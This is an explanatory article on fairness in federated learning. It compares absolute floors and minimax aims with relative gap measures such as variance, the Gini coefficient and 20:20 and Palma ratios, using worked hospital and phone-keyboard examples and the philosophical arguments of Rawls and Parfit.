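# Absolute and relative performance fairness across client subgroups in federated learning

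## Federated training and the subgroups a shared model serves

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners hold and do not pool. The owners, called clients, may be phones or hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data, a central server combines the copies, and every client gets the combined model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for phones, where the most useful training data (what people type, which photos they keep) is often the data people least want to upload.

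Because everyone gets the same model, it works worse for some than for others. A keyboard model can predict the next word well across a country but badly for speakers of one dialect. A model that predicts deaths can help most hospitals in a group but give misleading predictions to one. Anyone setting a requirement to protect the worst served needs to know how the training works, what the server can find out about the clients, and what counts as a subgroup.

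### One round of federated averaging

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are on some data; lower is better. For next-word prediction, a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word the user typed. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is easier to explain, but a slight change to the model either makes it jump or leaves it unchanged, so training uses the loss and people usually report accuracy afterwards.

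The algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging, repeats the same round many times:

1. The server sends the current model, a long list of numbers (parameters) written $w$, to a random selection of clients.
2. Each selected client takes a small batch of its own examples, works out which way to move the parameters to lower the loss on that batch, moves them a little, and goes on to the next batch. Each such move is a local step.
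3. Each client sends its changed parameters back.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples. The result opens the next round.

The quantity that these rounds try to make small is

$$F(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k F_k(w), \qquad F_k(w)=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \ell_{k,i}(w).$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients, $\ell_{k,i}(w)$ is the loss on example $i$ of client $k$, $F_k$ is that client's mean loss over its $n_k$ examples, and the weights $p_k$ add up to 1. Usually $p_k$ is the client's share of all the data, $n_k/n$. With that choice, $F$ is the average loss on all clients' data combined (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021, *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*), also known as the empirical risk, and clients with more data have more influence on it.

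Suppose ten hospitals hold 10,000 patient records, with 4,000 at the largest, 2,000 at the next and 500 at each of the other eight. Weighted by their share of the records, the hospitals have weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05 each for the eight small ones. One model parameter starts the round at 1.00. Local training moves it to 1.20 at the largest hospital, 1.10 at the second and 0.80 at each of the small ones. The server computes 0.4 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.10 + 8 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 1.02. The shared parameter rises, although eight of the ten hospitals lowered it. With equal weights, it would have fallen to 0.87.

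A client's size also affects its local training, before the averaging. A client that goes through its data $E$ times in batches of $B$ takes $E n_k/B$ local steps. With one pass and batches of 50, the largest hospital takes 80 steps and a small one takes 10, so the largest can move its copy of the model farther from the common starting point.

Clients take many local steps to reduce communication, because phones upload slowly but compute quickly on their small datasets. McMahan and colleagues found that more local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with averaging after every step. Averaging separately trained networks doesn't always work, though. When they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, the resulting network performed poorly. When both started from the same parameters and trained on different images,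 the average had a clearly lower loss than either network. Federated averaging relies on this second result by starting all clients from the same shared model in every round.

If every client takes part and takes a single full-gradient step, a round is ordinary gradient descent on $F$. With many local steps, however, each client's copy moves toward the minimum of its own $F_k$, and the average of those minima need not be the minimum of $F$. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* reports a trial at three clinical sites in which extra passes over the local data in each round made performance drop abruptly. Longer training improved performance at some sites and worsened it at others, so the choice of when to stop also favours some clients over others.

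### A phone keyboard and ten hospitals

The phone keyboard belongs to the *cross-device* setting, in which clients are personal devices that may number in the millions, and many of them take part in training once or never. Google trains language models for its Android keyboard, Gboard, separately for each pairing of language and country. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that these populations range from 0.8 million phones for Portuguese in Portugal to 16.6 million for Portuguese in Brazil. Each training round waited for at least 6,500 phones, which is under 1 per cent of the smaller population and about 0.04 per cent of the larger. Training the next-word models took between 530 and 3,600 rounds. The server had little control over which phones took part, because a phone was eligible only while charging on an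 unmetered network and had to wait two to six days before taking part again.

The ten hospitals belong to the *cross-silo* setting, in which clients are organisations, sometimes as few as two, each with its own data store. Their machines are nearly always available, so all of them can train in every round, and the server can keep records about each one between rounds. In a real example, *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025) trained models across 21 Brazilian hospitals with 17,022 patients to predict death from 22 routine measurements, such as age, temperature and platelet count, and five rounds were enough.

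Hospitals also have to agree to join, whereas phones join more or less by default. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who build, study or use cross-silo systems. The obstacles they raised included trust between organisations, privacy law and the difficulty of persuading clients to take part. Few called communication costs a major problem, though much of the research is about them. A hospital can therefore refuse to take part or bargain over how well the model must serve it, while a phone owner can opt out but has nobody to bargain with.

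The settings also differ in what the server receives. In the hospital group it typically receives each hospital's parameters and record count, and it can collect each hospital's loss too, while patient records stay at the hospital. In the keyboard system raw text originally stayed on the phone as well, but parameters can reveal what was typed. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked the training of Gboard's next-word model and recovered a user's typed words with high accuracy, largely in the right order. Google's defenses include secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum of many phones' updates, and random noise that hides any one phone's contribution. Performance measurements are summarized too. According to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), the server gets approximate averages and percentiles of the phones'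 reports, which can show that a tenth of phones in a round had a high loss but not which ones.

Google has since changed the arrangement. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, now in production for Gboard, in which phones upload their training examples in encrypted form. Decryption and training happen inside trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a server whose memory the operator cannot read. Each phone ties its upload to particular programs, which anyone can inspect in a public log, and only those programs can decrypt the data. The operator receives only the programs' output, such as a finished model with noise added. Under the older definition of federated learning, raw data never leaves the client. Here it does, but the client still controls which computations can use it. This protection depends on the hardware,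 and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current versions have known weaknesses. Training still proceeds in rounds of 6,500 devices' data, and a fairness requirement is still hard to meet for the same reason as before, because the operator cannot look up how well the model does for a given phone.

### Heterogeneity and held-out data

Heterogeneity means that clients' data distributions differ. For example, one hospital may treat older patients than another or run its blood tests on different machines, and one phone's owner may use more slang than another's. The term does not cover differences in how much data clients hold. Under heterogeneity, the $F_k$ can have quite different minima, in which case no single $w$ is best for every client.

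*Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* tested the effect of differences between sites by building artificial sites from Brazilian patient data and making them steadily more different from each other. Federated averaging performed worse as the differences grew. When the sites differed most, models that each site trained alone predicted cancer better than the shared model. Centralised training does not remove the problem either. In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) sent 41 brain-tumour models, all trained on pooled data, to 32 institutions. The models did well at most institutions but noticeably worse at several, and individual failures occurred even at institutions that had contributed training data.

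Measuring how well a model serves anyone requires held-out data, meaning data not used in training. Each hospital can set aside some of its records, and the Brazilian study held out 20 per cent. For phones, Wang and colleagues recommend holding out whole clients, because the model will mostly serve phones it never trained on. A server without phone identifiers cannot assign phones to the training or test population, but each phone can randomly assign itself to one.

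### Three things called a subgroup

The word "subgroup" covers three cases here, and a requirement that protects one may do nothing for another.

The simplest subgroup is a single client. This makes sense for hospitals, which are identifiable, have long-lived records and have staff who can complain if the model performs poorly. For a keyboard app, it would mean guaranteeing performance on every phone, most of which have never contacted the server.

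A subgroup can also be a set of clients, either fixed in advance by region or phone model, or made up of whichever clients the model serves worst. *Federated Learning with Relative Fairness* (Nakakita, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) uses the average loss over a chosen fraction of clients with the largest losses. If that fraction is one fifth, the subgroup contains two of ten hospitals. For British English on Gboard, with an estimated 2.4 million phones, it contains nearly half a million phones that nobody can list. Membership also depends on the model, because if training improves the two worst-served hospitals enough, two others take their place.

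The third case is a demographic group spread across clients, such as women or patients over 80, with some members at every hospital. Client-level figures can miss a model's poor performance for such a group. Suppose that at each of the ten hospitals the model is right for 95 per cent of younger patients, who make up four fifths of its patients, and for 70 per cent of older ones. Each hospital then reports an accuracy of 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 per cent, so the hospitals look equal even though accuracy is 25 points lower for older patients at all of them. With a phone keyboard, each client usually has one owner, so a demographic group is also a set of clients, but often neither the phone nor the server has a record of who belongs to it.

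Terms vary across papers. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) uses "group fairness" for demographic groups and "performance distribution fairness" for evenness across clients. Its "client-level fairness" concerns who gets to take part in training, not how well the model then works.

### What poor service costs

A keyboard might suggest the wrong words to a user in Glasgow who mixes English with Scots, and change words the user meant to type. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in live tests through the share of words that users modify and the number of words they type per minute. For British English, a new model for ranking candidate words reduced the share of modified words by 1.99 per cent and increased typing speed by 0.38 per cent. Both figures are averages over everyone in the test. The average speed gain would be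 the same if nineteen users in twenty typed 0.66 per cent faster and the twentieth typed 5 per cent slower.

Wichmann and colleagues scored their models by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across the 21 hospitals, the federated neural network's AUC was on average 0.06 higher than that of the hospitals' own local models. At the Hospital Estadual de Luziânia it was 0.088 lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.153 lower. Out of every hundred pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the federated model put about nine more in the wrong order than the local model did. If doctors used such a score to decide who needs intensive care first, patients in Luziânia would be worse off with the federated model, despite its better average. The smallest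 hospital, with 86 patients, gained 0.35. Its test set was a fifth of those patients, about 17 people, and the confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.62, so the gain is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

A requirement meant to prevent this can take two forms. Absolute fairness, or a *floor*, guarantees every subgroup a minimum performance or, equivalently, a maximum loss. Relative fairness, or a *small gap*, limits the difference, ratio or spread of performance between subgroups. Nakakita and colleagues note that federated methods have mostly pursued absolute fairness and that a floor does not ensure a small gap. A small gap does not ensure a floor either, since ten hospitals with equally poor models have no gap between them.

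## Stating the requirement as a floor, a difference or a ratio

Floors and small gaps start from the same figures, one loss for each subgroup. For a single client $k$, the figure is its mean loss $F_k(w)$. For a group $g$ with members at several clients, such as patients over 80, it is the mean over all $n_g$ examples that belong to the group:

$$F_g(w)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{i\in g_k}\ell_{k,i}(w),$$

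where $g_k$ is the group's examples at client $k$. Each hospital can work out its own part of the sum and send the server only a total and a count. Pooling has a cost, though. If older patients have a loss of 0.4 at nine hospitals and 0.9 at the tenth, with equal numbers at each, the group's loss is 0.45, and nothing in that figure points to the tenth hospital.

### A fixed threshold and the minimax aim

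The plainest floor is a fixed threshold. Someone chooses a number $\zeta$ in advance and requires

$$F_g(w)\le \zeta\quad\text{for every subgroup } g.$$

In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) use the term bounded group loss for the requirement that each group's loss stay below a threshold. Among the models that meet it, they look for the one with the lowest average loss. Each group can have its own threshold $\zeta_g$, which makes sense if one group's outcomes are harder to predict. If no model gets a group below its threshold, they take that as a sign that the group needs more data or more informative features.

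A model can meet a threshold on a subgroup's mean loss and still fail badly on some of its members. If a tenth of a hospital's patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is right 90 per cent of the time but wrong about every patient who died. Hu, Wu and Smith, in *Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss*, therefore add a conditional version that sets a separate threshold on the mean loss for each true outcome. With a threshold of 0.8 for patients who died and 0.3 for survivors, a group in which a fifth died has a mean loss of at most 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, so the conditional thresholds also limit the group's overall loss.

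The minimax aim has no number in it. It asks for the model whose worst subgroup loss is as low as possible:

$$m^{*}=\min_{w}\ \max_{g}\ F_g(w).$$

A developer who adopts the minimax requirement learns $m^{*}$, the lowest achievable worst-group loss, only after training, and it may be poor. Setting a fixed threshold at exactly $m^{*}$ imposes the same requirement. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) notes that a fixed threshold makes sense only if it is at least $m^{*}$, because no model can do better than that for every group at once. A threshold slightly above $m^{*}$ can be the better choice, since a small relaxation sometimes greatly reduces average loss. The paper also warns that if the measure is the false-positive rate (for a mortality model, the share of survivors it flags as likely to die), a model that never flags anyone reaches the minimax optimum of zero,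 even though it identifies none of the patients who die.

A minimax requirement alone may not determine which model to choose, because several models can share the same worst loss. With three subgroups, losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 are as good in the minimax sense as losses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Diana and colleagues break the tie by taking the lowest average loss. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) instead minimises the second-highest loss among the tied models, then the third-highest, and so on.

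The minimax aim in federated learning goes back to *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019). Because nobody knows in what proportions the clients' data will appear when the model is in use, the paper considers every weighted mix of the clients' distributions and minimises the loss on the worst mix. The loss on a mix is a weighted average of the clients' losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the client with the highest loss. Protecting against the worst of all possible mixes therefore protects the worst-off client. Considering a narrower set of mixes gives weaker protection. When there are very many clients, the paper favours protecting clusters of clients rather than individual ones.

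Mohri and colleagues call this aim "good-intent fairness", while *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) calls it Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare.

### Measures of the gap

According to *Fairness in Federated Learning*, the dominant definition in the federated literature is similar performance across clients or groups of clients. This definition doesn't specify how to measure similarity, and the possible measures behave quite differently. The example in this section is ten hospitals with losses of 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.50, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and a mean loss of 0.50.

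The difference is the highest loss minus the lowest, $\max_k F_k-\min_k F_k$, here 0.60. It depends on two hospitals and ignores the other eight.

The variance is the mean squared distance from the mean, here 0.032. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) made it the usual measure in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*. They call one model fairer than another if its accuracies are more uniform across devices, and they mostly judge uniformity by the variance. They did not ask for identical accuracy, which they thought made no sense across a huge network of phones with very different data. Their definition only compares models, so turning it into a requirement takes a limit. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026) set one in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, where a model has $\varepsilon$-loss parity if the variance of the clients' losses is at most $\varepsilon$.

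They then propose replacing each loss with the client's loss gap, $r_k(w)=F_k(w)-F_k^{*}$, where $F_k^{*}$ is the lowest loss the client could reach by training on its own data alone, and limiting the variance of the $r_k$. This can change which client counts as worse off. Suppose one hospital has a loss of 0.60 and could reach 0.55 alone, while another has a loss of 0.30 and could reach 0.10. The first has the higher loss, but the second has the larger loss gap, 0.20 against 0.05. A flexible model can fit a few dozen records almost perfectly, so the estimate of a small hospital's $F_k^{*}$ will be too low unless someone measures it on held-out records.

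The Gini coefficient comes from the study of income. It is the average absolute difference between all pairs of clients, divided by twice the mean:

$$G=\frac{1}{2K^{2}\bar F}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|F_j-F_k\right|.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all clients are equal and approaches 1 when one client accounts for the whole total. For the ten hospitals it is 0.19. *FedGA* (2025) uses it, together with the standard deviation, to measure the spread of client performance. *FedGA* computes it from accuracies, while Nakakita and colleagues compute it from losses, which can give very different values, as a later example shows.

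The relative unfairness index, also from Nakakita and colleagues, is a ratio. Its numerator is the mean loss of the worst-served fraction $\alpha$ of clients and its denominator the mean loss of the best-served fraction $\beta$. In general form it reads

$$\mathfrak{R}_{A,B}(w)=\frac{\max_{a\in A}\sum_k a_k F_k(w)}{\min_{b\in B}\sum_k b_k F_k(w)}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are sets of weights that add up to 1, chosen from $A$ and $B$ respectively. With ten hospitals, capping each weight in $A$ at $1/(0.2\times10)=0.5$ makes the numerator the mean loss of the worst fifth, because the largest weighted sum puts 0.5 on each of the two hospitals with the highest losses. The same cap in $B$ makes the denominator the mean of the two lowest losses.

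Different fractions correspond to different measures of income inequality. With $\alpha=\beta=0.2$, the index is the 20:20 ratio, which OECD's *Income inequality* page defines as the average income of the richest fifth divided by that of the poorest fifth. For the hospitals it is 0.80 / 0.30 = 2.67. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the index corresponds to the Palma ratio and is 0.90 / 0.35 = 2.57. (Nakakita and colleagues give the two fractions in both orders; this order fits the OECD's definition.) However, the Palma ratio divides shares of the total rather than averages. The worst hospital contributes 0.90 to the total loss and the best four together contribute 1.40, so the Palma ratio is 0.64, a quarter of the index. Perfect equality gives an index of 1 but a Palma ratio of 0.25, so a limit copied from one to the other would be wrong by a factor of four.

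The choice of fractions is a decision about which clients matter. Cobham and Sumner (2013), in *Is It All About the Tails?*, argue that every inequality measure contains a value judgement. The Palma ratio at least makes its judgement explicit, they argue, whereas the Gini coefficient reacts most to changes in the middle of the distribution, though this is not obvious from the measure. They leave out the middle because the households between the poorest 40 per cent and the richest 10 per cent receive about half of national income in most countries. This pattern in incomes gives no reason to expect a similar one in hospitals' losses.

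The measures give different results when every hospital's loss rises. The table shows the ten hospitals with their current losses, with every loss doubled, and with 0.50 added to every loss.

| Measure | As given | All doubled | 0.50 added to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest loss | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| Difference | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Variance | 0.032 | 0.128 | 0.032 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
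| 20:20 ratio | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1.63 |
| Palma ratio | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Doubling every hospital's loss leaves all the ratio-type measures unchanged, which is useful when the change is only one of units. For example, a loss in base-2 logarithms is 1.44 times the same loss in natural logarithms, so a limit on the difference or variance is meaningless without the base. Adding a positive constant to every loss is more worrying, because the ratios improve even though every hospital is worse off, while the difference and variance don't change.

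A model can look fairer by a ratio and still be less accurate for both the best-served and worst-served clients. Nakakita and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 simulated clients. Federated averaging had a 20:20 index of 2.14. Scaffold, a variant that corrects for clients' local updates moving the model in different directions, looked fairer, with an index of 1.61. But it was less accurate on average (0.137 against 0.170), for the best-served fifth of clients (0.345 against 0.394) and for the worst-served fifth (zero against 0.0006). Both models were inaccurate, which the index alone does not show.

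### Three models for a majority and a minority

Suppose a majority makes up 90 per cent of the people a model serves and a minority 10 per cent, and that three candidate models reach these accuracies:

| Model | Majority | Minority | Average | Lowest | Difference | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.933 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 4.4 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.894 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 1.6 |
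| Third | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.0 |

The average is 0.9 times the majority's accuracy plus 0.1 times the minority's, so for the first model it is 0.855 + 0.078 = 0.933, the highest of the three. The second model is the minimax choice because it has the highest minimum accuracy, 0.84. The third has no gap between the two groups.

The model chosen under a fixed accuracy floor depends on the threshold. At a minimum accuracy of 0.75, all three models qualify and the first has the best average. At 0.80, the first no longer qualifies, and the second has the better average of the remaining two. At 0.85, no model qualifies, whereas the minimax objective would still select the second. A limit of 0.05 on the difference between groups leaves only the third model, which is less accurate than the second for both groups. Gap limits are usually criticized for allowing this outcome.

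Changing the group sizes here changes the average but not the minimum, the difference or the ratio. The first model has the higher average until the minority reaches about 45 per cent of the population; after that, the second model does.

### Why difference and ratio disagree

If one model has accuracies of 0.99 and 0.96 for two groups, and another has 0.69 and 0.66, the difference is 0.03 for both models. The first model's error rates are 1 and 4 per cent, a ratio of 4, while the second's are 31 and 34 per cent, a ratio of about 1.1. Both models meet a limit of 0.05 on the difference, but only the second meets a limit of 2 on the error ratio, even though it is much less accurate for both groups.

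The ratio also depends on whether it compares error rates or accuracies. The accuracy ratios are 0.96 / 0.99 = 0.97 and 0.66 / 0.69 = 0.96, so on accuracy the first model looks very slightly more equal. The Gini coefficient has the same problem, since for the first model it is 0.008 on the accuracies and 0.3 on the error rates. The difference is 0.03 whether it is computed from accuracies or error rates.

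Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) studied which form researchers use and why in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, a paper at the fairness, accountability and transparency conference (FAccT). They talked with five teams that had used one of the two forms to train models for papers at FAccT 2021 and 2022. In this small sample, all five had used the difference because earlier work had, and none gave a theoretical or empirical reason for the choice.

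The paper works out how the two relate. Let $M_0$ and $M_1$ be the two groups' values of some measure between 0 and 1, $\epsilon_d=|M_1-M_0|$ the difference, and $\epsilon_r$ one minus the smaller value over the larger. Then

$$\epsilon_r=\frac{\epsilon_d}{\max\{M_0,M_1\}}.$$

The denominator is at most 1, so $\epsilon_r$ is never smaller than $\epsilon_d$, and a limit on the ratio also limits the difference. However, a small difference can still come with a large ratio. If two groups have false-positive rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the difference is only 0.01, but the first group is twice as likely to be wrongly flagged.

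How much the choice between a difference and a ratio matters depends on where the values lie. Under the bounds that Yeh and colleagues derive, if two error rates between 0.01 and 0.41 differ by 0.03, $\epsilon_r$ can be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.75. If the values lie between 0.55 and 0.95, as accuracies often do, the same difference limits $\epsilon_r$ to between 0.03 and 0.05, so the choice hardly matters.

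They also drew 1.5 million random logistic regression models for each of several settings, using data on criminal reoffending and false political statements. When the models had no access to race or party, the differences in false-positive and false-negative rates were small even though nobody had tried to reduce them, while the ratio measure still ranged from 0 to 1. A limit on the difference may therefore not reject any models in such a setting.

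Yeh and colleagues advise using the ratio unless the application gives a reason not to, or better, reporting both. That seems right for error rates and losses near zero. For accuracies of good models, the ratio adds almost nothing, as in the case of 0.99 and 0.96. The ratio can also mislead when error rates are very low. Rates of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent differ by a factor of ten although both groups get excellent service, and with few held-out records, such a small denominator is mostly noise. Yeh and colleagues analysed only two groups. With more groups, the natural extension is to compare the highest and lowest values, but their results do not automatically carry over.

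### What the written requirement must name

"The model must be fair to all ten hospitals" cannot be checked. "On the fifth of its 2025 records that each hospital held out, the mean loss in natural logarithms is at most 0.50 at every hospital, and the 20:20 ratio across hospitals is at most 2" can. A requirement of this sort has to settle four things:

- Subgroups: single clients, a worst-served fraction of them, or named demographic groups, and in the last case whether the limit applies to the pooled group or to its members at each client.
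- Measure: loss (with its units), accuracy or a particular error rate, and for a gap the exact formula, including the fractions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ if it is a ratio of worst to best.
- Data: which held-out records, from what period, and whether they include clients that took no part in training.
- Threshold: a number for each limit, or an explicit statement that the aim is minimax and promises no number, together with what happens if no model meets it.

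## Deciding whether to require a floor or a small gap

Sometimes no model meets both a floor and a limit on the gap, and whoever writes the requirement has to decide which to prioritize. In the earlier example of a majority and a minority, prioritizing the floor seems the obvious choice, because closing the gap completely made predictions worse for both groups. The choice is harder when the gap itself does harm, or when the same loss means different things for different subgroups.

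### The case for a floor

The best-known philosophical support for a floor comes from John Rawls. His difference principle permits inequalities in income, wealth and positions of power only if they are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, a society that follows the principle picks the feasible economic system under which its least advantaged class does best, as long as basic liberties and fair opportunities are secure. The minimax aim applies the same principle to models instead of economic systems, and to low loss instead of income. A large hospital may then have a much lower loss than a small one if no other model would give the worst-served hospital a lower loss.

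Rawls wrote about the institutions of a whole society, so this is only an analogy, but the reasoning carries over. If the worst-served hospital already does as well as it could under any model, a more equal model would not help it, so its staff have little reason to ask for one.

Rawls also argued against stopping at a fixed minimum. He considered societies that guarantee everyone a decent minimum and, beyond that, maximise average welfare. Bounded group loss has the same structure, with the loss threshold as the minimum. Rawls objected that once everyone has the minimum, the worse off may gain nothing from further progress and may even lose by it. With a threshold of 0.50, for example, a developer could let a hospital's loss rise from 0.42 to 0.50 to lower the average loss. Rawls also expected endless argument about where to set the minimum, whereas the difference principle determines its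 level.

But Rawls conceded, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that this kind of view is much harder to argue against than plain maximisation of average welfare. If the minimum is high enough for people to accept even the worst position, they have less reason to put avoiding that position above all else. For a mortality model, the threshold might be the loss below which doctors can safely act on the predictions. A small further improvement at the worst-served hospital could then matter less than a large one at the other nine. A threshold copied from last year's results has no such justification, so the minimax aim is better in that case.

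The main philosophical argument against requiring equality for its own sake is the levelling-down objection. Parfit (1995) argues in *Equality or Priority?* that if inequality is bad in itself, a misfortune that leaves the better off as badly off as everyone else must be an improvement in one way, even though it helps nobody. On that view, it would be in one way better to remove the eyes of sighted people, even without giving them to the blind. The equivalent for a model would be to insert random errors into the majority's predictions until accuracy for the majority fell to the minority's level.

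A common reply is that hardly anyone values equality alone. Parfit describes pluralist egalitarians, who want both more equality and more welfare. He compares three outcomes: everyone has a welfare of 150; half have 199 and half 200; half have 101 and half 200. Most pluralists would rank the second above the first, because it is much better for everyone and only slightly unequal. They would rank the first above the third. They would also condemn blinding the sighted, all things considered. But they still have to say that blinding them would be better in one way, and the objection is that it would not be better in *any* way. Parfit (2012) later insisted that a moral theory has to be plausible about which facts make an outcome better, as well as in its overall verdicts.

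Someone writing a fairness requirement doesn't need to settle that dispute, because both sides reject levelling down overall when it helps nobody. A limit on the gap alone allows it, because the limit doesn't account for how well anyone does. Blinding the sighted would satisfy such a limit as well as curing the blind would.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that much of the field has adopted this position without meaning to, which they call "strict egalitarianism by default". Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it catches 70 of every 100 cases among Black patients and 90 of every 100 among white patients. The developers first lower the cut-off for Black patients, which raises the number caught to 80 but causes more false alarms, and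 they judge that any more would be unacceptable. They can still close the gap by raising the cut-off for white patients until the system catches only 80 of their cases too. Ten more of every 100 white patients with a future cancer then go without follow-up, and no Black patient benefits.

Developers rarely set out to lower the better-served group's rate. A classifier is less sure about some patients than others, and changing its decisions on the uncertain ones loses the least accuracy. The most accurate way to bring two groups' rates together is therefore to change uncertain decisions in both groups, which raises one rate and lowers the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and in both examples the better-served group's rate fell while the other's rose. They point out that developers usually report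 only the remaining gap, which doesn't show whose rate fell.

Those examples don't prove that the better-served group's loss was avoidable, so the paper also tests an alternative, a minimum rate for each group. On a standard dataset about adults' incomes, it raised women's rate of positive decisions to the level that the equality constraint gave them, without lowering the rate or the accuracy for men. This supports floors, but a floor on positive decisions is easy to meet, because developers can raise a group's rate by lowering its cut-off, and at worst accuracy suffers. They have no similar adjustment for a hospital's loss, and if the hospital's records are few or uninformative, a floor may be unattainable whatever they do.

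### The case for a small gap

A fixed floor puts no limit on how far the majority can pull ahead. Suppose every hospital must have a loss of at most 0.50, and this year's losses run from 0.30 to 0.50. Next year's model brings nine hospitals down to 0.10 and leaves the tenth at 0.50. The new model still meets the requirement, but the tenth hospital has gained nothing from a project to which it contributes data. Minimax training would have lowered that hospital's loss if any model could, but if none could, it would also allow all the gains to go to the other nine.

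Rawls thought that under a minimum of this kind, people at the bottom become resentful because others' prosperity does nothing for them, and they withdraw from public life. Nakakita and colleagues say that one of the worst possible results of ignoring relative fairness is a digital divide, in which part of the population falls behind because technology serves it badly. Neither offers evidence about gaps in model performance. The worry is more concrete for hospitals because they can leave the federation. Erraji and colleagues suggest that uneven results may discourage clients from taking part. When a hospital leaves, the federation can no longer train on its records.

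A gap also matters by itself when people compete for something scarce. Suppose a region has ten free intensive-care beds and two hospitals, each with ten patients who need one. A model flags patients for admission without raising false alarms, and a lottery allocates the beds if it flags more than ten patients. If the model flags nine patients at the first hospital and six at the second, the first hospital's patients get six beds on average and the second's get four. If it flagged only six at the first hospital too, each hospital's patients would get five beds on average. Making the model worse at the first hospital would therefore move an average of one bed to the second, and ten patients would be treated either way.

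Raising the second hospital's figure from six to nine would also produce five beds each, and is the better remedy if it is possible. But raising both hospitals from six to nine would change nothing, because each hospital's share of the beds depends only on the ratio of the two figures. With twenty free beds, however, every flagged patient gets a bed, so making the model worse at the first hospital leaves three patients untreated and helps nobody.

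Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down when one group can benefit only if another loses an advantage, as in the case of the ten beds. One of their examples is college athletics in the United States, where colleges cannot afford to fund women's teams as well as they have long funded the most prestigious men's teams, so equal funding means cutting the men's. They also accept it as a temporary form of protest. For example, when a lawsuit tried to stop same-sex marriages in Benton County, Oregon, the county pressed for equal marriage by suspending all marriage licences until the courts ruled on the state's law. They doubt that either justification often applies to machine learning, where classifiers have no information about limits such as the number of beds and developers seldom ask about them.

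Parfit describes a kind of egalitarianism that avoids the levelling-down objection, in which the worse off have a claim to be raised to the general level, but not to have others brought down. This seems the most defensible reason for caring about the gap in a service such as a phone keyboard, where one user's good suggestions take nothing from another's. The size of the gap then indicates how much the worst-served users may gain, and a developer can act on it without trying to minimise it. Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise recommend equality measures as a warning that a system treats groups differently, and object only to using them to choose which model to deploy.

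### Levelling down with eight points

A geometric example from Nakakita and colleagues shows that the model with the best worst-case performance may not have the smallest gap. The task is to place one centre for eight points on a plane. Each point stands for a client, the centre for the shared model, and the distance between them for the client's loss. The minimax choice is (0, 0), which minimises the largest distance, whereas (0, −0.25) minimises the difference between the largest and smallest distances.

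| Points | Distance from (0, 0) | Distance from (0, −0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| (0.71, 0.35) and (−0.71, 0.35) | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71) | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| (0, −1) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Farthest | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Nearest | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Farthest minus nearest | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.885 | 0.888 |

The move cuts the gap almost in half and lowers the ratio of farthest to nearest distance from 2.0 to 1.4, because the nearest point's distance rises by half. The farthest distance also rises slightly, so the second centre is less fair by the measure a floor uses.

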